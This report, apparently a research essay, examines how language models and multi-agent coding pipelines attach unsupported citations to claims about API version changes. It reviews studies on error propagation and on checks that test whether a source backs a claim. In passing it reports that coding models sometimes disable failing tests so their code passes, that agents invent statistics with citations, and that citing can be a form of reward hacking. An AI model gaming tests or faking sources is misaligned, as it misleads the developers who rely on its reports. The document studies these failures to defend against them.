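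van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the cause inside Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. They gave it the same question with a relevant document and with an irrelevant one, then swapped parts of its internal calculations between the two runs to see which parts changed its decision to cite. The decision depended heavily on whether the same name appeared in the question and the document, such as "Uganda" in a question about its capital. The part of the calculation that represented the answer itself mattered less than they had expected. The model can therefore decide to add a link partly separately from working out the answer.

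Matching names would be a poor way to choose sources for version facts. NumPy's manual for version 1.19 repeats the name `compare_chararrays` several times, while the release notes for 2.0.0 list its removal in one entry of a long list. A model that matches names could easily cite the old manual for the removal, although the manual doesn't cover it. No study in this report tested that case, and larger models may choose their links differently.

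Wallat and colleagues argue that citations deserve trust only if they are faithful, meaning that the model actually relied on the cited source. For a developer who opens the link, it matters more whether the source supports the claim. If the release notes for NumPy 2.0.0 list a function as removed, the claim that it was removed is well founded even if the model produced it from memory. But most people don't open every link, so it also matters how the model produced the claim. A model that answers from memory and adds a link afterwards will be wrong about recently changed functions, and the links in those answers will look as convincing as the links in its correct answers about older functions.

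Training a model to search better does not seem to be enough to make it cite the passages it used. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct final answers. None was clearly better than the original model at citing the passage it had used, and one was slightly worse. The test could reliably detect only differences of about seven points or more, so it may have missed a small improvement.

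### Trust in links that people do not open

Links make people trust an answer more, even though few people look at them. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask ChatGPT ten questions each in March 2024 and rate their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. Some people saw no links, some saw one, and some saw five. The researchers found the links by searching Google for pages that matched the answer after ChatGPT had written it, so ChatGPT had used none of them. For some participants, they replaced the links with random ones from other people's questions.

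Average trust was 7.73 without links, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one link and five was too small to be meaningful. After the researchers allowed for age, education and other factors, relevant links raised trust by about 0.39 points. Even random links raised it by about 0.13, so people only partly distinguished relevant links from unrelated ones.

People checked the links for 193 of 1,976 answers, just under 10%. Checking meant only moving the mouse over a link and seeing its address, so the share who read the page must have been lower. Even seeing the address seems to have helped, because people who checked random links trusted the answer no more than one without links. Those who checked also gave lower ratings in general, perhaps because they were already suspicious.

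The participants chose their own questions and had no reason to act on the answers. A developer about to change working code has more reason to open the link and may be more careful. But the URL alone would not reveal the errors that Onweller and colleagues found most often. A link to the release notes for the wrong version looks as official as a link to the right ones.

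## What happens when an unsupported conclusion reaches the next stage?

A developer who reads a model's answer can open its link, but in many coding tools the answer goes to another model. One agent researches a question, and others turn the findings into a plan, write the code and review it. Each agent often receives only the previous one's output, so a false claim about a version can end up as an ordinary line of code with no link attached.

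### One wrong version number

Suppose a team wants to move a program from NumPy 1.26 to 2.4. The program calls `np.compare_chararrays`, which NumPy removed in version 2.0.0. The research agent receives a garbled search result and reports that the removal came in 2.5.0. The other agents then do their work without adding errors.

| Stage | What the agent sees | What it passes on | What it leaves out |
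|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Search results | "NumPy 2.5.0 removed `np.compare_chararrays`. Use `np.char.compare_chararrays`," with a link to the release notes for 2.5.0 | The text of the search results |
| Plan | The research note | "Upgrade to NumPy 2.4. The text-comparison code needs no changes until 2.5." | The function's name, its replacement and the link |
| Code | The plan and the program | A new requirement, `numpy>=2.4,<2.5` | The reason for the upper limit |
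| Review | The changed line | Approval | |

The research note is easy to check. Anyone who opens the link and searches for the function's name will not find it.

The plan is harder to check because it follows from the note. If NumPy had kept the function until 2.5, the old calls would have worked in 2.4. An agent that compares the plan with the note will find no mistake, and the plan alone doesn't show which function to look up.

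By the review stage, no false statement remains. The requirement is for version 2.4 or later but not 2.5, which is a valid instruction to the installer. Developers often exclude the next release as a precaution, so the limit looks normal. The calls that will fail are in a file nobody edited, so a reviewer who looks only at the changed lines won't see them.

A derived statement, such as an upper limit in a plan, is harder to trace than the original claim because the same limit could come from many facts or from none. To check it, the reviewer has to work out which claim it depends on and then find a source for that claim. Keeping the source link in the plan would save the reviewer that work.

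### How errors become harder to find

Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, measured this effect with financial figures in a chain of four agents. A researcher agent extracted figures from company filings, an analyst calculated changes and ratios, a writer turned the results into a report, and a reviewer checked the report for consistency without seeing the filings. Singh and Pawar inserted 346 wrong figures into the researcher agent's output for 140 questions, changing dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points.

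In their model, an error passes through four states, called raw fact, derived, narrative and invisible. In their example, the researcher gives Boeing's costs as $71.2 billion when the true figure is $63.1 billion. The analyst calculates an 8.3% rise from the wrong figure, and the writer attributes the rise to supply chain problems. The reviewer approves the report because it is consistent. In the NumPy example, the research note is the raw fact and the upper limit is derived from it.

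The first experiment tested how many of the inserted errors could still be found at each stage. GPT-4o looked for suspicious figures without access to sources, while a simple program compared the figures with reference values. The table shows the percentage each found.

| Output checked | GPT-4o | Comparison program | At least one of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0 | 91.9 | 97.7 |
| Analyst | 60.4 | 73.1 | 84.4 |
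| Writer | 53.2 | 65.0 | 76.3 |
| Reviewer | 50.9 | 67.1 | 76.3 |

The largest drop came when the analyst turned the raw figures into calculations. The reviewer's edits to the report made little difference, probably because they didn't change the figures much.

Some of the decline may be harmless. In a later experiment with a different model, only 60.7% of the wrong figures were still in the final report even when nothing checked them, so the agents had dropped the rest. A checker cannot find a figure that has been dropped. But a percentage calculated from that figure may remain, and a count of the original wrong figures would miss that percentage.

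The second experiment tested whether better models could find the errors in the researcher's output without sources. Llama 3 70B found 51.4% of them, and Qwen3.5-397B, the best of the five models compared, found 87.0%. Every model scored by error type was better at spotting wrong percentages than wrong dollar amounts, because a large change in a percentage often looks absurd. A wrong version number is more like a wrong dollar amount, because 2.5.0 looks as plausible as 2.0.0 without the release notes.

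In the third experiment, Singh and Pawar compared a chain with no checks, a chain with one check at the end, and a chain with a check at each of the three handoffs between agents. All the checks used the same program to compare figures with reference values.

| Result | No check | Check at the end | Check at each handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong figures in the final report (%) | 60.7 | 58.4 | 16.2 |
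| Reports without any inserted error (%) | 18.6 | 20.0 | 68.6 |
| Consistency score (1 to 5) | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than the method, but their comparison is not quite fair. The checks at the handoffs passed corrections to the next agent, while the check at the end could only flag errors, so it could not reduce the number of errors in the report. It might have done much better if it had sent the report back for correction.

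The checks at the handoffs also left gaps in reports. In 87 of 266 interventions, the next agent dropped the wrong figure but didn't include the right one. These gaps probably explain much of the lower consistency score. The score also didn't measure whether the figures were true, so a smooth report based on a false figure could score well.

### What an 89.3% escape probability means

Singh and Pawar define the *escape probability* at a handoff as the share of errors that the check there missed. The first check detected 75.4%, so the escape probability was 24.6%. It rose to 48.3% at the second handoff and 89.3% at the last.

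The researchers multiplied these probabilities to predict how many errors would survive all three checks. Of 1,000 errors, 246 would pass the first check, 119 of those (48.3%) would pass the second, and 106 of those (89.3%) would pass the third. They therefore predicted that 10.6% of errors would survive, but measured 16.2%. They attribute the difference to rounding and format changes that the checks could not match.

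A more basic problem is probably that the researchers seem to have calculated each probability from all 346 errors. Multiplying the probabilities works only if each one is calculated from the errors that reach that check. If the second check had caught 51.7% of the errors that the first one missed, the two would have caught about 88%. But all three checks together caught 76.9%, only 1.5 points more than the first check alone.

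By the last handoff, only about a quarter of the wrong figures were still in the text. If we count only the wrong figures still present at each handoff, the escape probabilities are roughly 22%, 26% and 57%. Errors still became harder to catch, but the 89.3% includes many that were no longer in the text.

The results support an early check. The later checks added little partly because they used the same method as the first, so a figure in a format the program could not match would pass all of them. But Singh and Pawar tested only numbers from company filings, with older models such as GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and they had reference values for the checks. A false claim about a renamed function has no number to compare, and its chances of escaping the checks could be quite different.

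### Where the errors start

Deliberately inserting errors shows how a chain handles a mistake, but not where mistakes arise in normal use. Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, looked for naturally occurring errors in six deep research agents. They reconstructed each run from what the product displayed, then split the text into single claims and planned actions. Language models checked the claims against the pages the agent had retrieved.

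The researchers linked two errors if the later one followed from the earlier one or depended on it. Suppose an agent wrongly concludes that NumPy removed a function in 2.5.0. If it later claims that the function works in 2.4, that claim follows from the first. If it then plans a search for other functions "also removed in 2.5.0", the plan depends on the same false conclusion. These links form a chain that leads back to a *source error*, which led to the others.

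In the Gemini and OpenAI systems, more than 57% of source errors occurred in the first third of the run, compared with about 33% if they were spread evenly. Part of the difference may be due to how source errors are defined, because an error near the end has few later steps to influence and so rarely counts as one. Salesforce's open-source system had fewer early source errors, and more than 40% of its errors occurred in the last third.

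Faulty actions that followed from an earlier false claim were also uncommon. In the five systems that displayed their plans, they made up only 0.2% to 1.8% of planned actions, whereas 10% to 15% of all claims had no support in the retrieved pages. Most unsupported claims therefore did not send the research in a wrong direction, although they could still end up in the report. Zhan and colleagues chose their 100 questions because these tended to provoke errors, so the rates may be lower for ordinary questions.

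An early error can be hard to correct even when the agent keeps searching. Zhan and colleagues found that agents used much less of what they retrieved late in a run, even though the later results were often more relevant. An agent that has already settled on 2.5.0 might therefore find the right release notes and not use them.

### Which agent is to blame?

An early false claim is only one cause of bad citations. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traced citation errors through three open-source research systems: Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. In each, a searcher collects material from web pages, a researcher writes notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. MS-Agent also has a reporter, which writes the chapters.

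They started with a sentence in the final report that its citations did not support, then compared it with the material its author had received. They looked for four types of error:

- The sentence says something that the material does not support.
- It relies on material that had no citation.
- It relies on cited material but has no citation itself.
- It has citations, but not all the ones it needs.

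If they found one of these errors, they blamed that agent and stopped. Otherwise they moved back to the agent that had supplied the material and repeated the test, until they found an error or reached an original web page.

They also tested random samples of each agent's sentences, whether or not those sentences reached the final report. The table compares the two results.

| System | Agent | Sampled sentences with an error (%) | Share of errors in the final report (%) |
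|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | Orchestrator | 30.9 | 84.7 |
| AI-Q | Researcher | 70.8 | 14.8 |
| AI-Q | Searcher (summaries) | 62.0 | 0.4 |
| MS-Agent | Orchestrator | 16.8 | 52.6 |
| MS-Agent | Reporter | 61.6 | 47.4 |
| TrajectoryKit | Orchestrator | 92.5 | 100.0 |

AI-Q's researcher made errors more than twice as often as its orchestrator, but most of the errors in the final report were attributed to the orchestrator. About 70% of the orchestrator's errors were citation problems, such as missing or incomplete citations, and the rest were unsupported statements. This weakens the case for checking only the research, because even perfect notes can still lose their citations when another agent writes the report.

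But the method probably overstates the orchestrator's role, because it works backwards and stops at the first error it finds. If the researcher invents a claim and the orchestrator then drops the citation, the method attributes the failure only to the orchestrator. In the NumPy example, a trace that starts from the plan would likewise stop at the missing link and never reach the false version number.

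The errors also depended on the models. TrajectoryKit uses the same small model for every agent, and 95% of the errors in its final reports were unsupported statements. Its orchestrator often cited sources for statistics it had invented. Agents that handled one document at a time usually did much better than those that combined several. In AI-Q, 3.8% of the extracts that the searcher took from single pages had an error, compared with 62.0% of the sentences in its summaries of several pages.

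Based on these results, Hirsch and colleagues tried two changes to AI-Q on 50 questions. One replaced the researcher's notes with extracts from the pages they cited, and the other told the orchestrator not to use information without a citation. Each raised citation recall by about five points, from 64.5% to nearly 70%, without noticeably changing the quality of the reports. The margins of error are almost as large as the gain, so some of it may be due to chance. The automated tracing also agreed with human annotators on only 76% of a sample of 50 sentences.

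### Do errors in research cost more?

Dex Horthy, who works at HumanLayer, a company that sells tools for coding agents, argues in *Advanced Context Engineering for Coding Agents* (Dex, 2025) that a bad line in a plan can lead to hundreds of bad lines of code, and a bad line of research to thousands. He therefore recommends that people focus mainly on reviewing the research and the plan.

Dex mainly uses "research" to mean studying how an existing program works, but his argument applies equally to a false API change. In one of two examples from his own work, an agent studied a bug in BAML, a programming language for working with language models, and wrongly concluded that there was no bug. Dex read the research, threw it out and started again with more guidance. The project approved the resulting fix the next morning.

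The other attempt failed. Horthy and a colleague spent seven hours trying to remove the Hadoop package from a program that depended on it. The research had not traced the dependencies far enough and contained the mistaken assumption that parts of the program could be moved without Hadoop. Horthy (2025) says in *No Vibes Allowed* that they eventually went back to a whiteboard.

These examples show that bad research can waste a lot of work, but their figures of hundreds and thousands of lines were not measured. The amount of wasted work depends on how much later work relies on the false statement. A wrong version number for one function may affect a single line, while a false report that a whole package has been discontinued could lead a team to replace it throughout a program.

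HumanLayer has also changed its advice. In July 2025 it stopped reading the code that its agents wrote. Horthy (2026), in *Why Software Factories Fail*, describes a time when the site was down, the agents could not fix the problem, and he had to search through code that nobody had read for months. He now recommends planning carefully and then reading all the code. He estimates that 30 minutes of planning can save hours of review, though this too is a judgement from experience.

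ZenML's *Evolving AI Coding Agent Workflows from Research-Plan-Implement to CRISPY* (2026) reports that reviewing plans at HumanLayer was less efficient than hoped. The plans ran to about 1,000 lines for roughly 1,000 lines of code, so reading a plan took almost as long as reading the code. The code also often differed from the plan, and reviewers then had to read both. A report of one API change is much shorter. Its six fields fit in a sentence or two, and checking them takes a few minutes if the link still works.

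HumanLayer also stopped showing the research agent the task its research was for. ZenML reports that agents that saw the task tended to return opinions about how to do it instead of facts about the program. For the NumPy upgrade, the research question could be "In which version did NumPy remove `np.compare_chararrays`?", whose answer is a fact someone can look up, instead of "Can we move to 2.4 without changing our code?"

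### What tests catch later

Compilers and tests may catch many of these errors anyway, and they will usually catch the false version number. The first test that calls `np.compare_chararrays` under NumPy 2.4 will fail, and the developer can correct the name in a minute, so an earlier check would have saved little time. If no test reaches that call, however, the program may fail only when someone uses it.

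The requirement `numpy>=2.4,<2.5` remains even after the correction. All the tests pass, and nothing connects the limit to the mistake that caused it. Months later, a developer who needs version 2.5 has to find out why the project excludes it.

Tests are much less useful for catching an invented removal. Suppose the research agent reports that NumPy has removed `np.char.compare_chararrays` too, and the coding agent writes its own comparison function to replace it. If that function works, every test passes. The team now has unnecessary code to maintain, and the passing tests make the change look justified. Tests can also fail to catch a change that the research agent missed, such as the reduced precision in NumPy 2.0, unless they check the results closely enough.

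The way companies train coding models may make this worse. Horthy explains that training typically rewards a model when its code passes the tests and does not penalize code that is unnecessary or hard to maintain. He admits he cannot prove that this harms programs over time, because no good measure exists. Models also sometimes disable a failing test so that their code passes, so the evaluation he describes reverses the model's changes to test files before running the tests.

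Horthy also mentions FrontierCode, a set of coding problems that penalises a model for writing tests that already pass on the old code. A similar check could expose a false report that NumPy has removed a function. If the old program's tests call the function and pass on the new version of NumPy, the function has not been removed. But someone has to run the old program before the agent rewrites it, and a team that trusts the research note has no reason to do that.

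## How can a workflow reject conclusions that have no supporting source?

Tests rarely expose a falsely reported API removal, so a team has to catch it before anyone plans around it. An *acceptance check* between the research step and the plan compares each factual conclusion with its cited page and passes on only those the page supports. Companies and researchers have built parts of such a check, but they tested them on subjects such as science, law and medicine, not on API changes.

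### What the check does

The check first splits the research report into single claims. "NumPy removed `np.compare_chararrays` in 2.0.0 and `numpy.chararray` in 2.5.0" contains two claims, and each needs its own six fields. Each claim must also name its package, function and version in full, because nobody can look up a claim like "the other one followed in 2.5.0" on its own.

Splitting a report into claims can miss some of them. *GANDR* (2026) describes a system that splits legal answers into claims and compares each one with its source. Its testers saw only the claims the system had produced, so they could not notice any it had dropped. A program can reduce this risk by listing every sentence in the report that produced no claim.

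For each claim, the research agent must supply a link and a short passage copied from the page. A program then opens the link and searches the page for the passage, which exposes invented addresses and quotations without requiring judgement. Anthropic warned in *Minimizing hallucinations* (2024) that models don't always copy text exactly, so the program should ignore differences in spacing. It should also fetch the page directly instead of relying on the search tool's text, because the tool may have merged separate entries.

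Next, a person or a second language model compares the page with every field of the claim. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for research reports, has instructions for this step that suit version facts well. Support is partial if a page supports only part of a claim. The model may combine several pages but not fill in a missing step. A page that fails to open doesn't count as evidence against the claim. If the model finds a better page, that page can show that the claim is true, but the original citation still fails.

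*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) counts a real publication cited with the wrong year as real, which is reasonable for checking whether a publication exists. A workflow that checks reported API changes needs a stricter rule about numbers. The version is often what the developer wanted to know, so the workflow must reject a claim that gives the wrong one.

The check then has four possible outcomes:

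| Outcome | When it applies | What the next stage receives |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | The page supports every field | The claim, link and passage |
| Correct | The page gives a different value for a field | The corrected claim, after a second check |
| Unknown | The page does not open, or leaves a field open | A question, marked as unanswered |
| Delete | The page contradicts the claim and offers no correct value | Nothing |

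A workflow also needs to limit how many times an agent may retry. The system in *Towards Mitigating Fabricated Consensus* (2026) allows a few repairs and, if those fail, reports the failure instead of a conclusion. *Research-Native by Construction* (2026) describes an agent that is not allowed to start writing until it has met at least one of its evidence requirements. If it has met only some, it writes the text and records the gaps.

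The check has to fail visibly when it can't run. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) points out that GitHub, where many teams store and review code, treats a skipped check as passed. If the checking program finds no link and reports "skipped", the unsupported change goes through.

After a claim passes, its source has to stay with it. In *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), a program checks that each agent's output still contains the claim's text, with the same status, source, evidence and history that the agent received. The program doesn't recheck whether the source supports the claim, but it would have caught the NumPy plan that dropped the function's name and link at the first handoff.

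### A real removal and an invented change

The table shows how the check handles two claims. The second is the false API change that a model could infer from two editions of NumPy's manual.

| | Real removal | Invented change |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | NumPy 2.0.0 removed `np.compare_chararrays` from the main namespace. Use `np.char.compare_chararrays`. | NumPy 2.0.0 renamed the function's parameters from `a`, `b` and `cmp_op` to `a1`, `a2` and `cmp`. |
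| Link | Release notes for 2.0.0 | Manual page for 2.0 |
| Passage | The entry in the list of removals | The list of parameters |
| Does the page open and contain the passage? | Yes | Yes |
| Package and symbol | Supported | Supported |
| Kind of change | Supported | Unsupported, as the page describes no change |
| Version | Supported by the heading | Unsupported, as the page gives no date for a change |
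| Replacement | Supported | New names supported, old names missing |
| Outcome | Pass | Unknown |

The invented change has a working link to an official page and a genuine quotation, so a program that checked only the link and the quotation would accept it. The claim is still unsupported because the manual lists the parameters without describing any change to them.

The research agent might respond by adding the manual for version 1.19 as a second source. Together, the two pages support both sets of names, but they don't show that the software changed, because NumPy may only have corrected its manual. The claim therefore remains unknown, and the plan should not include any work based on it.

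The rule can also cover conclusions that no single page contains, which developers often need. Suppose a team wants to know whether it can switch to `np.char.compare_chararrays` while it still uses NumPy 1.26. The manual for 1.19 lists that name, and the release notes for 2.0.0 recommend it. The team can record each of these as a claim with its own source, and then record "`np.char.compare_chararrays` works in 1.26" as a conclusion that depends on both. This makes it easy to see that neither source is about 1.26. The manual for that version would fill the gap.

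Negative claims are harder to source because, if a model reports that nothing about `compare_chararrays` changed in NumPy 2.5.0, there is no passage to quote. *GANDR* leaves such claims to future work. A team can replace the claim with a narrower one, that the release notes for 2.5.0 do not mention `compare_chararrays`, and a program can confirm this by searching the whole page. The record then needs the page's address, the search terms and the date instead of a passage. The narrower claim does not prove that nothing changed, because developers sometimes leave a change out of the notes or describe it under the name of a whole namespace. Running the software can show whether the function changed.

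### Rules and tools already in use

Wikipedia applies a similar rule to its human editors. As of April 2024, its verifiability policy required anyone adding material to show that a reliable source directly supports it, meaning that the source contains the information explicitly. Other editors may remove unsourced material or tag it "citation needed". If the cited source doesn't support the text, they can tag it "failed verification". In 2006, Wikipedia co-founder Jimmy Wales argued for removing unsourced claims "aggressively" instead of tagging them.

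Some of the policy's details would help with software too. It generally rejects wikis that anyone can edit, which would have excluded the fan page behind "Encanto 2". It also accepts organisations as sources about themselves, so release notes would qualify. In other ways the policy suits software poorly. It requires a citation only for quotations and for material that someone has challenged or is likely to challenge. It also forbids editors to combine sources into a new conclusion, but a team planning an upgrade has to reach some conclusions that way.

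Anthropic's *Reduce hallucinations* gives a version of the rule that developers can put in a prompt. After drafting a text, Claude looks for a direct quotation to support each claim. If it finds none, it removes the claim and leaves empty brackets in its place, so the reader can see that something is missing. But Claude is checking its own work, and the prompt doesn't prevent it from inventing a quotation.

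Anthropic's Citations feature prevents invented quotations. According to *Citations*, a developer supplies documents, and the system splits them into sentences. Claude's answer then gives the location of the sentences behind each claim, and software copies the text from that location. In the May 2026 version of *Citations*, Anthropic guaranteed that these locations are valid, but the sentence at a valid location may still not support the claim.

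With this feature, Claude can read a document's title but can't cite it, so a version number that appears only in the title can't be cited as evidence. A heading such as "NumPy 2.0.0" may also end up in a different piece of text from the removal listed below it. Developers can avoid both problems by dividing the document themselves and repeating the version number in every piece. They also have to check that each field has a citation, because the feature doesn't guarantee one. Anthropic warns that a prompt asking only for structured data may produce few citations or none.

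When Anthropic (2025) launched the feature, it reported that recall in its own tests was up to 15% better than in most systems developers had built themselves. Endex, a customer that makes software for financial firms, said that "source hallucinations and formatting issues" fell from 10% to zero. That figure combines invented sources with formatting mistakes, which are much less serious.

Slackbot, the assistant in the workplace chat program Slack, has a simpler check. Slack replaces links to files, messages, channels or people that don't exist with the words "Link not found". This only checks whether the linked item exists, so it wouldn't flag a false summary of a real message.

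The most complete proposal is Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*. They want research agents to store the path from each source to each claim, including the reasoning in between, and to block unverified claims from later stages. They propose four measures:

- *Provenance coverage* is the share of claims that a reader can trace back to a source.
- *Provenance soundness* is the share of citations whose source really supports the claim.
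- *Contradiction transparency* is the share of conflicts between sources that the report reveals.
- *Audit effort* is the average time an expert needs to check a claim.

The first two are close to citation recall and citation precision. Contradiction transparency covers conflicts between sources, which a claim-by-claim check can miss. For example, a model that cited only NumPy's migration guide for the removal of `chararray` in 2.0 could pass the acceptance check. The check would find the conflict only if it also read the release notes. Rasheed and colleagues support their proposal with arguments and an invented example, but don't report a test of a working system.

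### Citing during or after writing

A model can attach links as it writes or add them after finishing a draft. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on four sets of questions and claims, using Llama 3.1 8B for nearly every method. The table gives results for the most elaborate method of each kind. "Correct" combines the share of the model's citations that were right with the share of the right citations that it found. "Coverage" is the share of the expected citations that appeared in the answer.

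| Test set | Correct, during (%) | Correct, after (%) | Coverage, during (%) | Coverage, after (%) | Seconds, during | Seconds, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE (open questions) | 20.5 | 42.2 | 37.2 | 74.8 | 17.2 | 6.1 |
| LongBench-Cite (long documents) | 12.1 | 11.5 | 65.2 | 78.2 | 17.5 | 9.7 |
| REASONS (scientific papers) | 27.2 | 25.9 | 97.0 | 98.9 | 9.6 | 6.6 |
| FEVER (single factual claims) | 93.7 | 76.6 | 27.2 | 74.4 | 3.4 | 2.4 |

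Citing afterwards was faster on all four sets and had higher coverage. Two librarians rated a sample of answers from all the methods and found proper support for every claim in 78% of the answers cited afterwards and 69% of those cited during writing. The rate of citations that were invented or came from outside the supplied collection was still high, at 37% for citing afterwards and 41% for citing during writing. Saxena and colleagues recommend citing afterwards for most high-stakes work, and citing during writing when precision matters most.

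Of the four datasets, FEVER is the closest to a version fact. On it, the method that cited during writing made no wrong citations but left out most of the expected ones. Missing citations are safer than wrong ones in a workflow that stops claims without a source, because the check will catch them. The numbers need some caution, since Saxena and colleagues define recall and coverage in almost the same words, yet the same method scored 88% on one and 27% on the other. They also report that retrieving documents improved results throughout, but on ALCE it lowered correctness from 88% to 34% for the method that cited after writing.

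If a model adds citations after writing, it may post-rationalize, which means finding a page to fit what it wrote from memory. A workflow can reduce this risk by requiring links during the research and then having an agent check each link, seeing only the claim and the linked page.

### How many false claims remain

The benefit of a check depends on how many true claims it stops as well as how many false ones. Let f be the share of claims that are false before the check, s the share of false claims that it stops, and r the share of true claims that it stops by mistake. The false share among the claims that pass is then:

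**f(1 − s) / [f(1 − s) + (1 − f)(1 − r)]**

The numerator represents the false claims that pass the check, and the denominator represents all the claims that pass. For example, suppose 200 of 1,000 claims are false, so f = 0.2, and the check stops 80% of the false claims and 10% of the true ones. Then 40 false claims and 720 true ones pass, and the share of claims that are false falls from 20% to 5.3%.

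Now suppose the check only requires each claim to have a link. Models with search can nearly always supply one, so this check might stop 10% of the false claims and 2% of the true ones. Then 180 false claims and 784 true ones would pass, and 18.7% of the claims that pass would still be false. All of these inputs are illustrative, because nobody has measured them for API changes.

The second example also answers the objection that models will attach any link to satisfy the rule. The results of Onweller and colleagues suggest that they will if the rule requires only a link. Confirming that the source exists adds little. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, an automatic existence check agreed with human labels on only 46% of a sample, partly because it could not determine whether a real work supported the claim. Requiring a passage makes arbitrary links harder to use, and comparing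 that passage with every field makes them harder still to use.

The results also depend on how accurate the original research was. If only 2% of the 1,000 claims are false, the first check stops 16 false claims and 98 true ones. A team with research this accurate might reasonably check only the claims that would change its code.

The check tests whether a page supports a claim, although the formula treats it as a test of whether the claim is false. If a quarter of the false claims accurately repeat a page that is wrong, such as a planted page or an official page with a mistake, even a perfect comparison can stop at most three-quarters of the false claims.

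### How well models judge support

*Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured how often five automated checkers accepted supported claims and rejected unsupported ones. It tested them on 208 pairs of scientific claims and passages that people had labelled. The last two columns of the table apply these results to the example of 1,000 claims, treating supported claims as true and unsupported ones as false.

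| Checker | Supported claims accepted (%) | Unsupported claims rejected (%) | False share after the check (%) | True claims stopped, out of 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttrScore 3B | 90 | 54 | 11.3 | 80 |
| OpenScholar's checker | 50 | 92 | 3.8 | 400 |
| GPT-4o | 46 | 92 | 4.2 | 432 |
| RAGAS | 30 | 96 | 3.2 | 560 |
| DeBERTa | 25 | 97 | 2.9 | 600 |

None of the five checkers did as well as the illustrative check, which stopped 80% of false claims and only 10% of true ones. The four strict checkers let few false claims through but stopped at least half of the true ones. When Goo and colleagues ran the five checkers on the same agents' answers, the share of citations counted as unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%, depending on the checker.

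Such losses are a serious objection to a rule that deletes every claim that fails. Goo and colleagues' system therefore keeps every claim. If a passage doesn't support a claim, the system looks for another that does, checks it and moves the link to it. It flags the claims it can't repair. In a software project, a flagged claim could prompt someone to open the manual, which is better than losing a true warning about an API removal.

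They also show how a team can set a checker's strictness. Suppose the team has 99 citations that people have judged unsupported. It runs the checker on them and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. To catch at least 90% of unsupported citations, the team uses the 90th score as the cutoff and flags every new citation that scores at or below it. This works only if new unsupported citations resemble the 99 examples, so a cutoff set on scientific papers may fail on release notes. The method also doesn't limit how many supported citations the checker flags.

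Newer models may do better when they compare a claim with one short quotation. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-flash judged medical claims against quotations copied from their sources, and two people then labelled 70 of the claim-quotation pairs. Both agreed with the model on all 30 pairs it had called fully supported. Of the remaining 40, one person considered four fully supported and the other considered six. The model therefore erred by being too strict, although 30 pairs are too few to rule out an occasional false pass.

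Other tests found that checkers can be too lenient. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), researchers and an automated checker agreed on whether a claim had full support only 69% of the time. The checker was more lenient in 85% of the disagreements, so by the researchers' standard it wrongly passed about a quarter of all the claims. Agreement rose to 75% when the system that wrote most of the unclear claims was excluded. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), three models agreed with human labels 80% to 95% of the time, but GPT-5.2 tended to be too strict and Grok 4.1 Fast too lenient. A team should therefore test a checker on some of its own claims before relying on it.

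Models are also better at detecting a problem with a claim than at identifying what the problem is. *GANDR* flagged 87.5% of the claims that two people with legal training also questioned, and about 80% of its flags were justified. But when choosing among four verdicts, it agreed with them only 45.8% of the time. An automated checker can decide whether to stop a claim, but someone should review the claim before correcting or deleting it.

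### The cost of checking

Checking each claim means fetching a page and judging whether it supports the claim, so a long report can need hundreds of extra steps. The judgement doesn't have to be expensive. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 624 cited claims, many of which they had altered to contain errors. In one example, the claim called a Taylor series a finite sum, but the cited calculus textbook, though on the right topic, defines it as an infinite one.

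Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest at judging whether a source supports a conclusion, with 0.750 out of 1. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite scored 0.724 and cost less than a twenty-fifth as much per decision. The differences among all eight models could be due to chance. Opus also had an advantage because it was one of six models that drafted the answer key, which a person then reviewed. When those six disagreed about support, none matched the person's decision more than 67% of the time, so the hardest cases still need a human reader.

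A workflow can save money by having a program reject broken links and missing passages first, then sending every remaining citation to a cheap model. This is safer than judging only the citations that look suspicious. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, a model reviewed only the citations that an automatic check could not confirm as real, and the rest passed without review. That method had worked on earlier data but failed on the new collection. For version facts, it would also miss the most common problem, a real page that doesn't support the claim.

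Rasheed and colleagues answer the complaint about delay by arguing that a short check prevents much longer debugging. They mention checks that take milliseconds per claim, but that is the time to look up links a system has already stored. Fetching and reading a page takes longer. Their argument is stronger for claims that a lot of later work depends on than for mistakes that the first test will expose.

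## When is the software itself a better source than a web page?

Release notes are the developers' account of a change, but a program runs on the package itself. A coding agent can install a package and try a function faster than it can search the web and check a claim against a page. It can then cite the command it ran, the version it used and the output as its source, which anyone can reproduce. This works for only some version facts.

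### What each check can show

| Question | Where to look | What the answer leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Does this version exist? | The package registry | Whether it installs, and whether it is safe |
| Does it contain this function, with these parameters? | The installed package | Whether the function does what the program needs |
| Does a call fit the function? | A type checker, which reads the program without running it | Whether the result is right |
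| Does the call work? | A test that runs it | Inputs and settings the test does not cover |
| When did it change? | The changelog, and the source code the developers tagged for each release | Often, why it changed |

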